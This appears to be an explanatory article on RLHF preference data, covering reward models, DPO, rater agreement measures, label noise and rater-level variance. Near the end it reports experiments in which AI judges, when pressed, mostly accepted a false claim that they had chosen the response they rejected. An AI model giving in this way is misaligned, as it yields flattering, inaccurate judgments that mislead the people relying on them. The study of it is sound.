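# Scoring Human Raters After the Fact and Weighting Their Labels in Preference Data

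## What is preference data, and what does it mean to score raters after the fact?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers collect many thousands of these labels and use them to adjust the model so that it gives more of the kind of response raters pick. Raters get tired, misread, guess and hold different opinions, so some labels are more useful than others. Scoring raters after the fact means giving each rater a score based on labels already collected, possibly after a model has been trained on them.

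### From a choice to a trained model

RLHF normally begins with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and then from good answers that people wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, explains that developers train the model further because good answers are expensive to write and qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

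The survey takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers this second answer. A rater who preferred the first would be wrong. It is much less clear what a wrong choice would be in Lambert's example from *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, which asks which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Even on factual questions, a label is only relative. Lambert points out in the course's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative shown, so both can be incorrect.

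Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Raters for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Training usually discards the strength and keeps only the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. These don't identify the rater, so anyone who hopes to score raters later also has to keep the name or number of the person who chose. Most of the methods also need several raters to have seen the same comparison.

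The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give any response a numerical score, written $r(x, y)$. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

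If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With $n$ labels, that means minimizing the loss

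$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Without weighting, every label gets the same share, $1/n$, no matter who gave it. A weighting scheme gives some labels a larger multiplier than others.

Labels with equal shares can still have unequal influence. A label's pull on the reward difference is the slope of the loss, which equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. If the reward model already puts one response ahead by 3, a label that agrees has a pull of about 0.05, and a label that disagrees has a pull of about 0.95, some twenty times as much. So on an easy comparison, a rater who carelessly picks the worse response changes the reward model more than one who carefully picks the better response.

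Once the reward model exists, the language model practises against it. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In this setting the language model is called the policy, written $\pi$. Left alone, it would drift towards anything the reward model overrates, so the usual objective adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

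$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues stress that a reward model can be accurate on average over the collected comparisons and still fail, because optimization favors responses that the reward model scores far too high.

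Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labels and skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the policy that maximizes the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and produces a loss on the language model itself:

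$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

(Most papers write $\beta$ for $\tau$.) Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against their probabilities under the reference model. The sum again gives every label equal weight, so a rater's mistakes affect DPO in the same way.

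### Where human labels still count

AI models now do much of this judging, and the obvious reason is cost. In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert estimates that a preference label costs one to ten dollars or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI model. He says AI-written text has largely replaced human-written examples, but the shift is less clear for preference labels. Academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, yet the leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the preference labels for the latest models comes from humans, though Anthropic lists preference selection among its crowd workers' jobs in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

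Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Later studies that he cites got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI. If developers do the same, human labels will be concentrated on the comparisons where sensible people are most likely to disagree. That makes raters harder to score, since a rater who disagrees with the others on a hard comparison may have done nothing wrong.

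For some tasks, such as arithmetic or code, a program can check the answer, so developers don't need raters. But these checks cover only part of what people want from a model. For example, the first reinforcement learning stage in NVIDIA's training recipe *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses instructions that a program can verify, such as keeping a response under 200 words. This stage can lower the model's results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of how well responses match human preferences, so the recipe adds a later RLHF stage to recover the loss, with a negligible effect on instruction following. The training data for the reward model in a sister project, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), combined two collections of human preferences with a synthetic set on safety.

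Human comparisons can also hold information that AI judges miss. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about where advertisements appear in a chatbot's answers, gives direct evidence of this. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was the weakest judge tested before training. After DPO training on the human comparisons, it matched people's choices significantly better than much stronger models that were only prompted. This doesn't prove that an AI judge can't learn these preferences, since the stronger models didn't get the same training, but Qwen3-8B needed the human comparisons to learn them.

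Much other professional work has no automatic test either. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes AI companies paying professionals to write detailed criteria for a good financial analysis or good advertising copy. One worker in the article, Katya, took a job assessing chatbot conversations at short notice on a Sunday evening because her previous project had disappeared without warning. She worked until she had to sleep. The article doesn't report how good her last assessments of the night were, but a buyer might want to know, since she may have been tired by then.

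By then the buyer has usually paid for the labels. Lambert's textbook describes a typical contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Discarding whole batches is crude because good and bad raters work in the same week. Labels can also influence models long after they are collected. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open training recipe, gathered no new human labels for its RLHF stage and used a reward model that others had already released. Errors in a reward model can spread this way to systems whose developers never dealt with a rater.

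### Three meanings of "contribution"

Several existing methods do parts of the job of scoring raters after the fact. They measure different things, because a rater can contribute in different ways. None of them is called "retroactive contribution scoring", which is not the name of an established method.

A rater can contribute in three ways, and each has a corresponding matrix. The first is by labeling correctly. A confusion matrix gives the probability that a particular rater chooses each label, for each possible true label. The second is by giving answers that carry information about other raters' answers. Peer prediction, a family of methods for scoring people against one another, uses a score matrix that lists which pairs of answers from two raters earn a point. The third is by changing the trained model, for better or worse. A contribution matrix estimates how much each rater's labels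 changed each evaluation measure, with a row for each rater and a column for each measure.

A small invented dataset illustrates the difference. Five raters, R1 to R5, each choose the left response (L) or the right one (R) in the same eight comparisons.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | R | 7 of 8 |
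| R2 | L | R | L | R | L | R | R | L | 7 of 8 |
| R3 | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | 5 of 8 |
| R4 | R | L | R | L | R | L | L | R | 1 of 8 |
| R5 | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | L | 8 of 8 |
| **Majority** | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | L | |

The score in the last column is the quickest to compute, and it looks sensible at first. By this score, R5 is the best rater, R1 and R2 are close behind, R3 is mediocre and R4 is terrible.

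R3 chose left every time and may never have read a single response. R3 still agrees with the majority five times, because the majority chose left five times. Flipping a coin would produce four agreements on average. R3's votes also help determine the majority. Comparison 8 went to the left response by three votes to two and would be a tie without R3, so R5's perfect record depends on a vote from someone who may not have been paying attention.

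R4's one agreement in eight could be carelessness, but someone flipping a coin would score that low only about one time in 28. R4 may have been confused, for instance by misreading the instructions and marking the worse response each time. R4 may also have a different opinion, such as preferring short answers when the others prefer long ones.

R3 and R4 compare very differently under the three kinds of contribution. If the majority is taken as the truth, R3 scores much higher than R4. R4 scores higher if raters are judged by how well their answers predict other people's. R3 always gives the same answer, which doesn't help predict anyone else's, while R4 chose the opposite of R2 on all eight comparisons, so R2's choices can be worked out from R4's. The effect on the trained model depends on the test. If R4 really does prefer short answers, removing R4's labels would probably improve the model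 on a test written by R1, R2 and R5, and make it worse for users who share R4's taste.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model can't register any of this, because it assumes that all raters choose by the same rule. Liu and colleagues describe a common repair, which gives each rater $j$ a number $\beta_j$ that multiplies the reward difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, j) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[\,r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\,]\big)$$

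A rater with a large positive $\beta_j$ nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. A rater with a $\beta_j$ of zero is equally likely to pick either response, and one with a negative $\beta_j$ tends to pick the response with the lower reward. If the rewards follow the majority, R4's $\beta_j$ would be negative. No value of $\beta_j$ fits R3 well, because the formula has no term for a habit of clicking on the left.

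R4's negative $\beta_j$ is also ambiguous. A rater who misread the instructions and a rater with the opposite taste would get the same $\beta_j$ from these eight comparisons. A developer could reverse the first rater's labels and gain eight good ones, but reversing the second rater's labels would record that person as preferring what they had rejected.

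## How often do raters disagree, and why?

In published studies, two people who compare the same pair of responses typically disagree between a quarter and nearly half of the time. The rate depends on who the two people are, how close the responses are in quality and what the instructions ask for. One can infer little about the cause of disagreement from the rate, as R4's labels in the invented dataset showed.

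### Agreement rates

Later papers often quote two agreement rates from 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 72.6% agreement (plus or minus 1.5 points) among the raters who produced OpenAI's training data.

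These numbers don't show that OpenAI had better raters, because the first compares workers with the people who designed the task and the second compares workers with one another. The companies also selected and instructed workers differently. OpenAI gave applicants a screening test and wrote detailed instructions for each task. Anthropic let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, chose them mainly for the quality of their conversations, and checked agreement only afterwards. It's not clear that screening raised agreement, though, because a group OpenAI hired without the test agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened workers did, at 77.3% (plus or minus 1.3).

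Researchers don't agree with one another much more than raters do. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with hired raters 77% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the raters weren't necessarily closer to the researchers than the researchers were to each other. Disagreement among researchers is a problem for anyone who checks raters with gold items, which are comparisons with a known answer. If one researcher had written the answers alone, a colleague would have got about a quarter of them wrong.

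Newer studies cover more varied tasks and don't show clearly higher agreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of raters agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who guess between two options agree half the time, so 56% is much closer to guessing than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a project that sorts web documents into categories, gives the usual formula:

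$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater chose at random but kept the same overall share of each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

R3 and R5 from the invented dataset show why correcting for chance matters. R3 chose left all eight times, and R5 chose left five times. They agree on five of eight comparisons, or 62.5%, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. But the agreement expected by chance is also $1 \times 0.625 + 0 \times 0.375 = 0.625$, so kappa is 0. R1 and R5 agree on seven of eight. R1 chose left half the time, so the expected agreement is $0.5 \times 0.625 + 0.5 \times 0.375 = 0.5$, and kappa is $(0.875 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.75$.

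The correction also helps compare studies that gave people different numbers of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which people picked the best of four responses. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with hired raters 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. The table below puts these figures on the same scale as the others, assuming people chose each option equally often.

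| Who was compared | Options | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa under this assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers | 2 | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's training raters with one another | 2 | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Researchers with one another, early project | 4 | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Researchers and hired raters, early project | 4 | 38% or 46% | 25% | 0.17 or 0.28 |
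| Raters of persuasive arguments | 2 | 56% | 50% | 0.12 |

So 60% agreement on four options is about as good as 73% on two.

Cohen's kappa works for two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, copes with missing labels and can treat a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement than a complete reversal. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance $D_e$:

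$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For the persuasive arguments, the observed disagreement is 0.44 and the expected disagreement is about 0.5, which gives an alpha of 0.12. *STATe-of-Thoughts* reports 0.118. Agreement was much higher in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where three raters judged each of 400 pairs of responses from AI caregivers for people with dementia. Alpha was 0.59, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, was 0.52.

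A high kappa can also come from cleaning the data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) used a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, and got 0.489 on their raw labels. They then kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those three were too far apart. Kappa rose to 0.843. Dropping the comparisons with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. This filtering may well be sensible preparation for training a reward model, but it didn't make the raters more reliable.

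### Slips, close calls and vague instructions

People don't always agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied chatbots that remember facts about their users. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in only 68.0% of cases. The responses answered the participants' own questions using their own memories, so nobody else was better placed to judge them. Some participants may have changed their minds, and some may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Even so, if one person can't agree with their own choices 90% of the time over three days, it's hard to expect that level of agreement between two strangers.

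Suppose all raters have the same taste and disagree only because of slips, with each rater independently picking the wrong response one time in five. Two of them will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. Error rates of about 25% and 16% could therefore reproduce the Anthropic and OpenAI figures with no difference in taste. Real raters do differ in taste, so their slips are probably rarer than this, but we can't tell from an agreement rate how much disagreement comes from slips and how much from taste.

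Raters are more likely to slip on close calls. Participants in the memory study repeated 73.9% of the choices they had marked as "much" better and 58.6% of those they had marked as "slightly" better, although the second figure rests on only 29 comparisons. OpenAI found a similar pattern with summaries. Its researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with a person's, and about 65% on the hardest, in which both summaries came from the same model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a close call from Anthropic's data. A user wants help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The rater had to choose one, so the label may not reflect any preference.

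Vague instructions leave each rater to decide what "better" means. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who gave a single overall judgment agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. An overall judgment requires a trade-off between the two, and people make that trade-off differently. Even with separate questions, raters still disagreed on about a third of comparisons. OpenAI's researchers reached about 95% agreement on summaries they had discussed. The discussion may have cleared up misunderstandings, or some researchers may have given in.

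### Taste and values

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what raters disagree about in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets with several labels for each comparison. They called a pair of responses diverging if raters picked different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who thought it was significantly better.

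The researchers developed a list of ten causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

| Type | Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
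| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Response length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Either could be better, depending on how much the reader wants to know. Other disagreements seem to be about values. Another prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there were none, and the other began to list some.

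Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preferences and not rater error. I̶n̶ ̶fact̶,̶ the evidence is weaker than that.

The researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the raters. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so random clicking would also produce disagreements on pairs that differ in length. To show that length was the cause, the researchers would need the same counts for pairs on which raters agreed. Their definition of a diverging pair also excludes cases where every preference was slight, where close calls should be most common. Still, examples like the necklace make it hard to treat every dissenting label as a mistake.

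Whether a dissenting label counts as a mistake also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three views of that role. If raters extend the developer's judgment, a rater who departs from it has made an error. If they provide independent evidence about which answers are good, some variety is useful. If they have the authority to decide how the model should behave, a dissenting label is more like a vote. The paper places Anthropic's 2022 work under the second view because Anthropic hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

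### Relabeling the same data

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the effects of the item, the rater and the task format. They had 33 computer science students label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data, once in each of two formats. In one, students rated each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose one or neither. Each item had two raters, who labeled it in both formats. The instructions were deliberately general to leave room for personal interpretation.

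Agreement between the two students barely depended on the format. They gave the same answer 59% of the time (kappa 0.40) when they compared responses directly, and 54% of the time (kappa 0.38) when the researchers worked out preferences from their separate ratings. Students agreed with themselves across the two formats only 60% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other within one format. In another 28% of cases they had a preference in only one format, and in the remaining 12% their preference reversed.

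Large disagreements mostly fell on different items in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets of items was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. If some items were simply ambiguous, the same ones should have caused trouble in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

That conclusion may be too strong, because two labels are a poor measure of ambiguity. If two people choose at random on an ambiguous item, they will agree half the time, and when they do, the item will look clear. The experiment is also weak evidence about differences between individual people, since it changed the raters only by replacing the students with language models. The 60% result is more useful for scoring raters, because it means a rater's score could change noticeably if the same person did the same work in a different format.

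### Which datasets can support rater scores?

MultiPref includes rater identities and several labels for each comparison, both of which most scoring methods need. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, with four labels per comparison, two from experts and two from crowd workers. *ResponseRank* and *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) both count 227 raters, and *RE-PO* uses the identifiers to estimate each rater's reliability. Zhang and colleagues report 189 raters, and it isn't clear why the counts differ.

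The 227 raters gave an average of about 184 labels each. If the work was spread evenly, any two raters would share only two or three comparisons. That is too few to calculate a meaningful kappa, so a scoring method has to combine information from the whole dataset.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has three to five labels for each of about 12,000 pairs, from roughly 1,000 crowd workers. The public data doesn't identify the workers, so you can see which pairs people disagreed on but not whether the same person usually dissents.

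Most other public datasets contain even less information about rater disagreement. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, workers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, so normally only one person labeled each comparison. The public files include the chosen and rejected texts but not the worker's identity. The labels in UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, come from an AI model, and Cao and colleagues treat them all as the work of one virtual rater. Cleaning also removed information from the original HelpSteer2 release, which left out pairs with high disagreement and included only combined labels. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual labels.

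### The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF

When a dataset has no rater identities or repeated labels, researchers sometimes use a model to look for mistakes. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, to flag 125,334 of 321,600 samples (38.97%) in HH-RLHF as possibly noisy. Cleanlab usually trains a classifier on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags a sample when the classifier is confident enough in a different label.

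The 38.97% is probably a share of single responses, each marked as good or bad, rather than a share of comparisons. Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons, and the 321,600 samples are roughly twice that number. A rejected response can be excellent if the alternative was slightly better, so a classifier that sees only one of the two responses will flag many such labels even if the rater was right.

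The results for other datasets fit this explanation. The flag rate was between 1.44% and 6.09% for three datasets in which each response has its own score, and 47.77% for SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. If nearly half of SHP's labels were wrong, the dataset's labels would be little more accurate than random ones.

A classifier also learns what most raters prefer, so it would probably flag most of R4's labels whether R4 had misread the instructions or just liked short answers.

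Some flags point to real mistakes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that, on average, the models scored the rejected response higher in about 25% of pairs. They had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. Among the 500 pairs where the reward models scored the rater's choice furthest below the other response, GPT-4 agreed with the rater only 16.4% of the time. Where they scored the rater's choice furthest above the other response, GPT-4 agreed 95.6% of the time. In one pair where the reward models scored the rejected response higher, a user had asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice, which looks like a slip. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share a bias toward long, informative answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a mistake when the rater chose a short answer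 that was also good.

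## How does disagreement add variance to a reward model?

Suppose a developer hires two groups of raters in the same way, has both label the same comparisons, and trains a reward model on each group's labels. The two reward models will score some responses differently. Variance measures how much the scores would change from one such group to the next. Accidental mistakes and differences in taste both increase it, and collecting more labels reduces it. The number of additional labels needed depends largely on whether the errors are independent or cluster in particular raters.

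### Random flips

In the simplest case, every label has the same chance of coming out reversed, whoever gave it and whatever the comparison. This chance is the flip rate, $e$. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater really prefers the left response. The data will show a choice of left if the rater prefers left and no flip occurs, or if the rater prefers right and a flip occurs:

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

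Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so flips pull every probability towards 50%. At a flip rate of 0.2, a response that raters prefer 95% of the time wins only 77% of the recorded choices. The better response still wins more than half of the recorded choices at any flip rate below 0.5.

The reward model is trained only on the recorded choices. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best fit for an ordinary reward model predicts $q$ and not $p$. Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on a single pair in which one response was always better. The model's confidence in the better response settled near 80% at a flip rate of 0.2 and near 60% at a flip rate of 0.4.

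Lower confidence means smaller margins, where the margin is the reward of the better response minus the reward of the worse one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a flip rate of 0.2 turns a margin of 1 into 0.57 and a margin of 3 into 1.2. No margin can exceed 1.4, because no response can win more than 80% of the recorded choices. Large margins shrink the most, so the margins no longer add up. If A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, then A should beat C by 6, but the recorded choices imply margins of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4. No set of three rewards fits all of them.

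Each label also carries less information. The usual measure is Fisher information, which for one label and a margin $\Delta$ is

$$I(\Delta) = \frac{(dq/d\Delta)^2}{q(1-q)} = \frac{(1-2e)^2\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^2}{q(1-q)}$$

On a close call, $p$ and $q$ are both about one half, so the information in a label is $(1-2e)^2/4$, compared with $1/4$ without flips. A label on a close call therefore keeps $(1-2e)^2$ of its information, and the developer needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels for the same precision.

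| Flip rate | Information left in each label | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 4% | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 1% | 100 times |

The same square law applies when people compare whole models. Lee (2026) estimates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that if people prefer one model 56% of the time, a study needs about 731 judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If each judgment also had a 20% chance of being flipped, the 56% would fall to 53.6% and the study would need about 2,030 judgments.

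Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive a similar law for DPO and related methods. When the model represents good and bad responses similarly, the number of labels it needs grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$. When it represents them very differently, it can stay accurate at much higher flip rates. Im and Li checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, one that its internal representations separated well and one that they separated poorly. As they flipped more labels, accuracy stayed high for longer on the first set.

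### Errors that cluster in raters

Random flips average out over enough labels. A rater's habits average out only over enough raters.

Take all the comparisons in which one response is clearly longer. Let $p_h$ be the probability that rater $h$ picks the longer response, and let $p$ be the average of $p_h$ over everyone the developer might have hired. If every label comes from a new rater, the share of choices for the longer response has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$ after $n$ labels, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows. Real raters give hundreds of labels each, so we need to know how much of the variance belongs to the raters themselves. The variance of a single label splits into two parts:

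$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(1-p_h)\big]}_{\text{within raters}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_h)}_{\text{between raters}}$$

The part within raters comes from people who pick the longer response on some occasions and the shorter one on others, including by accident. The part between raters comes from steady differences, such as one person's liking for detail. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share that lies between raters:

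$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_h)}{p(1-p)}$$

It is also the correlation between two labels from the same rater. If each rater gives $m$ labels and there are $n$ labels in total, the variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,\big]$$

Statisticians call the bracketed term the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective number of labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces this calculation to Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

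Suppose 20 raters give 500 labels each and $\rho$ is 0.02. If the average rater picks the longer response half the time, a typical rater picks it between about 43% and 57% of the time. Even this small correlation gives a design effect of $1 + 499 \times 0.02 = 10.98$, so the 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 911 independent ones. More labels from the same 20 people would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed the number of raters divided by $\rho$, which is 1,000 here. If the recorded labels also contain random flips at a rate of 0.2, the 911 are equivalent to only about 330 clean ones.

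Nobody has directly measured $\rho$ for real raters, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Lee gives the same formula for the design effect and found almost no extra variance in real data, but that check grouped the labels by prompt, not by rater. Indirect evidence suggests that $\rho$ is above zero. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the reliability of individual raters, and most scores fall between 0.5 and 0.8. Some of that spread is estimation error, particularly for raters with few labels.

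$\rho$ also varies between features of the same dataset. It could be close to zero for questions of fact and large for length or tone. If it were 0.02 for some feature of MultiPref, where raters averaged about 184 labels each, the design effect would be 4.7, and the dataset's roughly 41,800 labels would give as much information about that feature as about 9,000 independent labels.

### Errors that every rater shares

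Hiring more raters averages out the differences between them, but not an error they all make. Suppose the developer wants to know how often users would prefer the longer response, and raters as a group pick it five percentage points too often, perhaps because it looks like more work went into it. The table below shows the typical error in the estimate from 10,000 labels when $\rho$ is 0.02 and the true share is near one half.

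| Raters | Labels each | Effective labels | Typical error, no shared lean | Typical error, five-point shared lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 911 | 1.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 200 | 50 | 5,051 | 0.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 2,000 | 5 | 9,259 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

When raters lean the same way, their labels are biased, and adding more raters only gives the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Checks on agreement won't reveal the bias either, because raters who share a lean agree more often.

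Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could produce a bias of this kind. Raters who spend weeks on distressing material might start to prefer different responses, and if many work under the same conditions, their preferences might shift in the same direction. Averaging their labels would not remove this shift, even if the raters never influenced one another. The paper offers a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data. They also cite a better established example, which is that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's own views.

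### Choices that raters don't recognize

Raters can miss some errors even when they look at the label again. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online for what looked like an ordinary preference task. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and had to explain some of the choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had picked it. People missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

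In one case, the question was about Lucifer and the morning star, and the participant chose a response that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% is not a flip rate, because labeling platforms don't normally swap people's choices. Wu's explanation page also showed only one response, so participants couldn't compare the two again. Many seem to have remembered something about their real choice, since the explanation fitted the response they had originally chosen in 34.5% of the swaps. It fitted the swapped response in 21% and was too vague to tell in 35.5%. Even so, the experiment suggests that asking raters to justify their labels is an unreliable way to catch wrong ones, because people will often justify a label they never gave.

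AI judges had related problems. Wu calmly told fifteen models, most of them now old, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Some of the resistance came from the judges rereading their own reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 had answered with only a letter, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu pressed the judges to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

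### What accuracy hides

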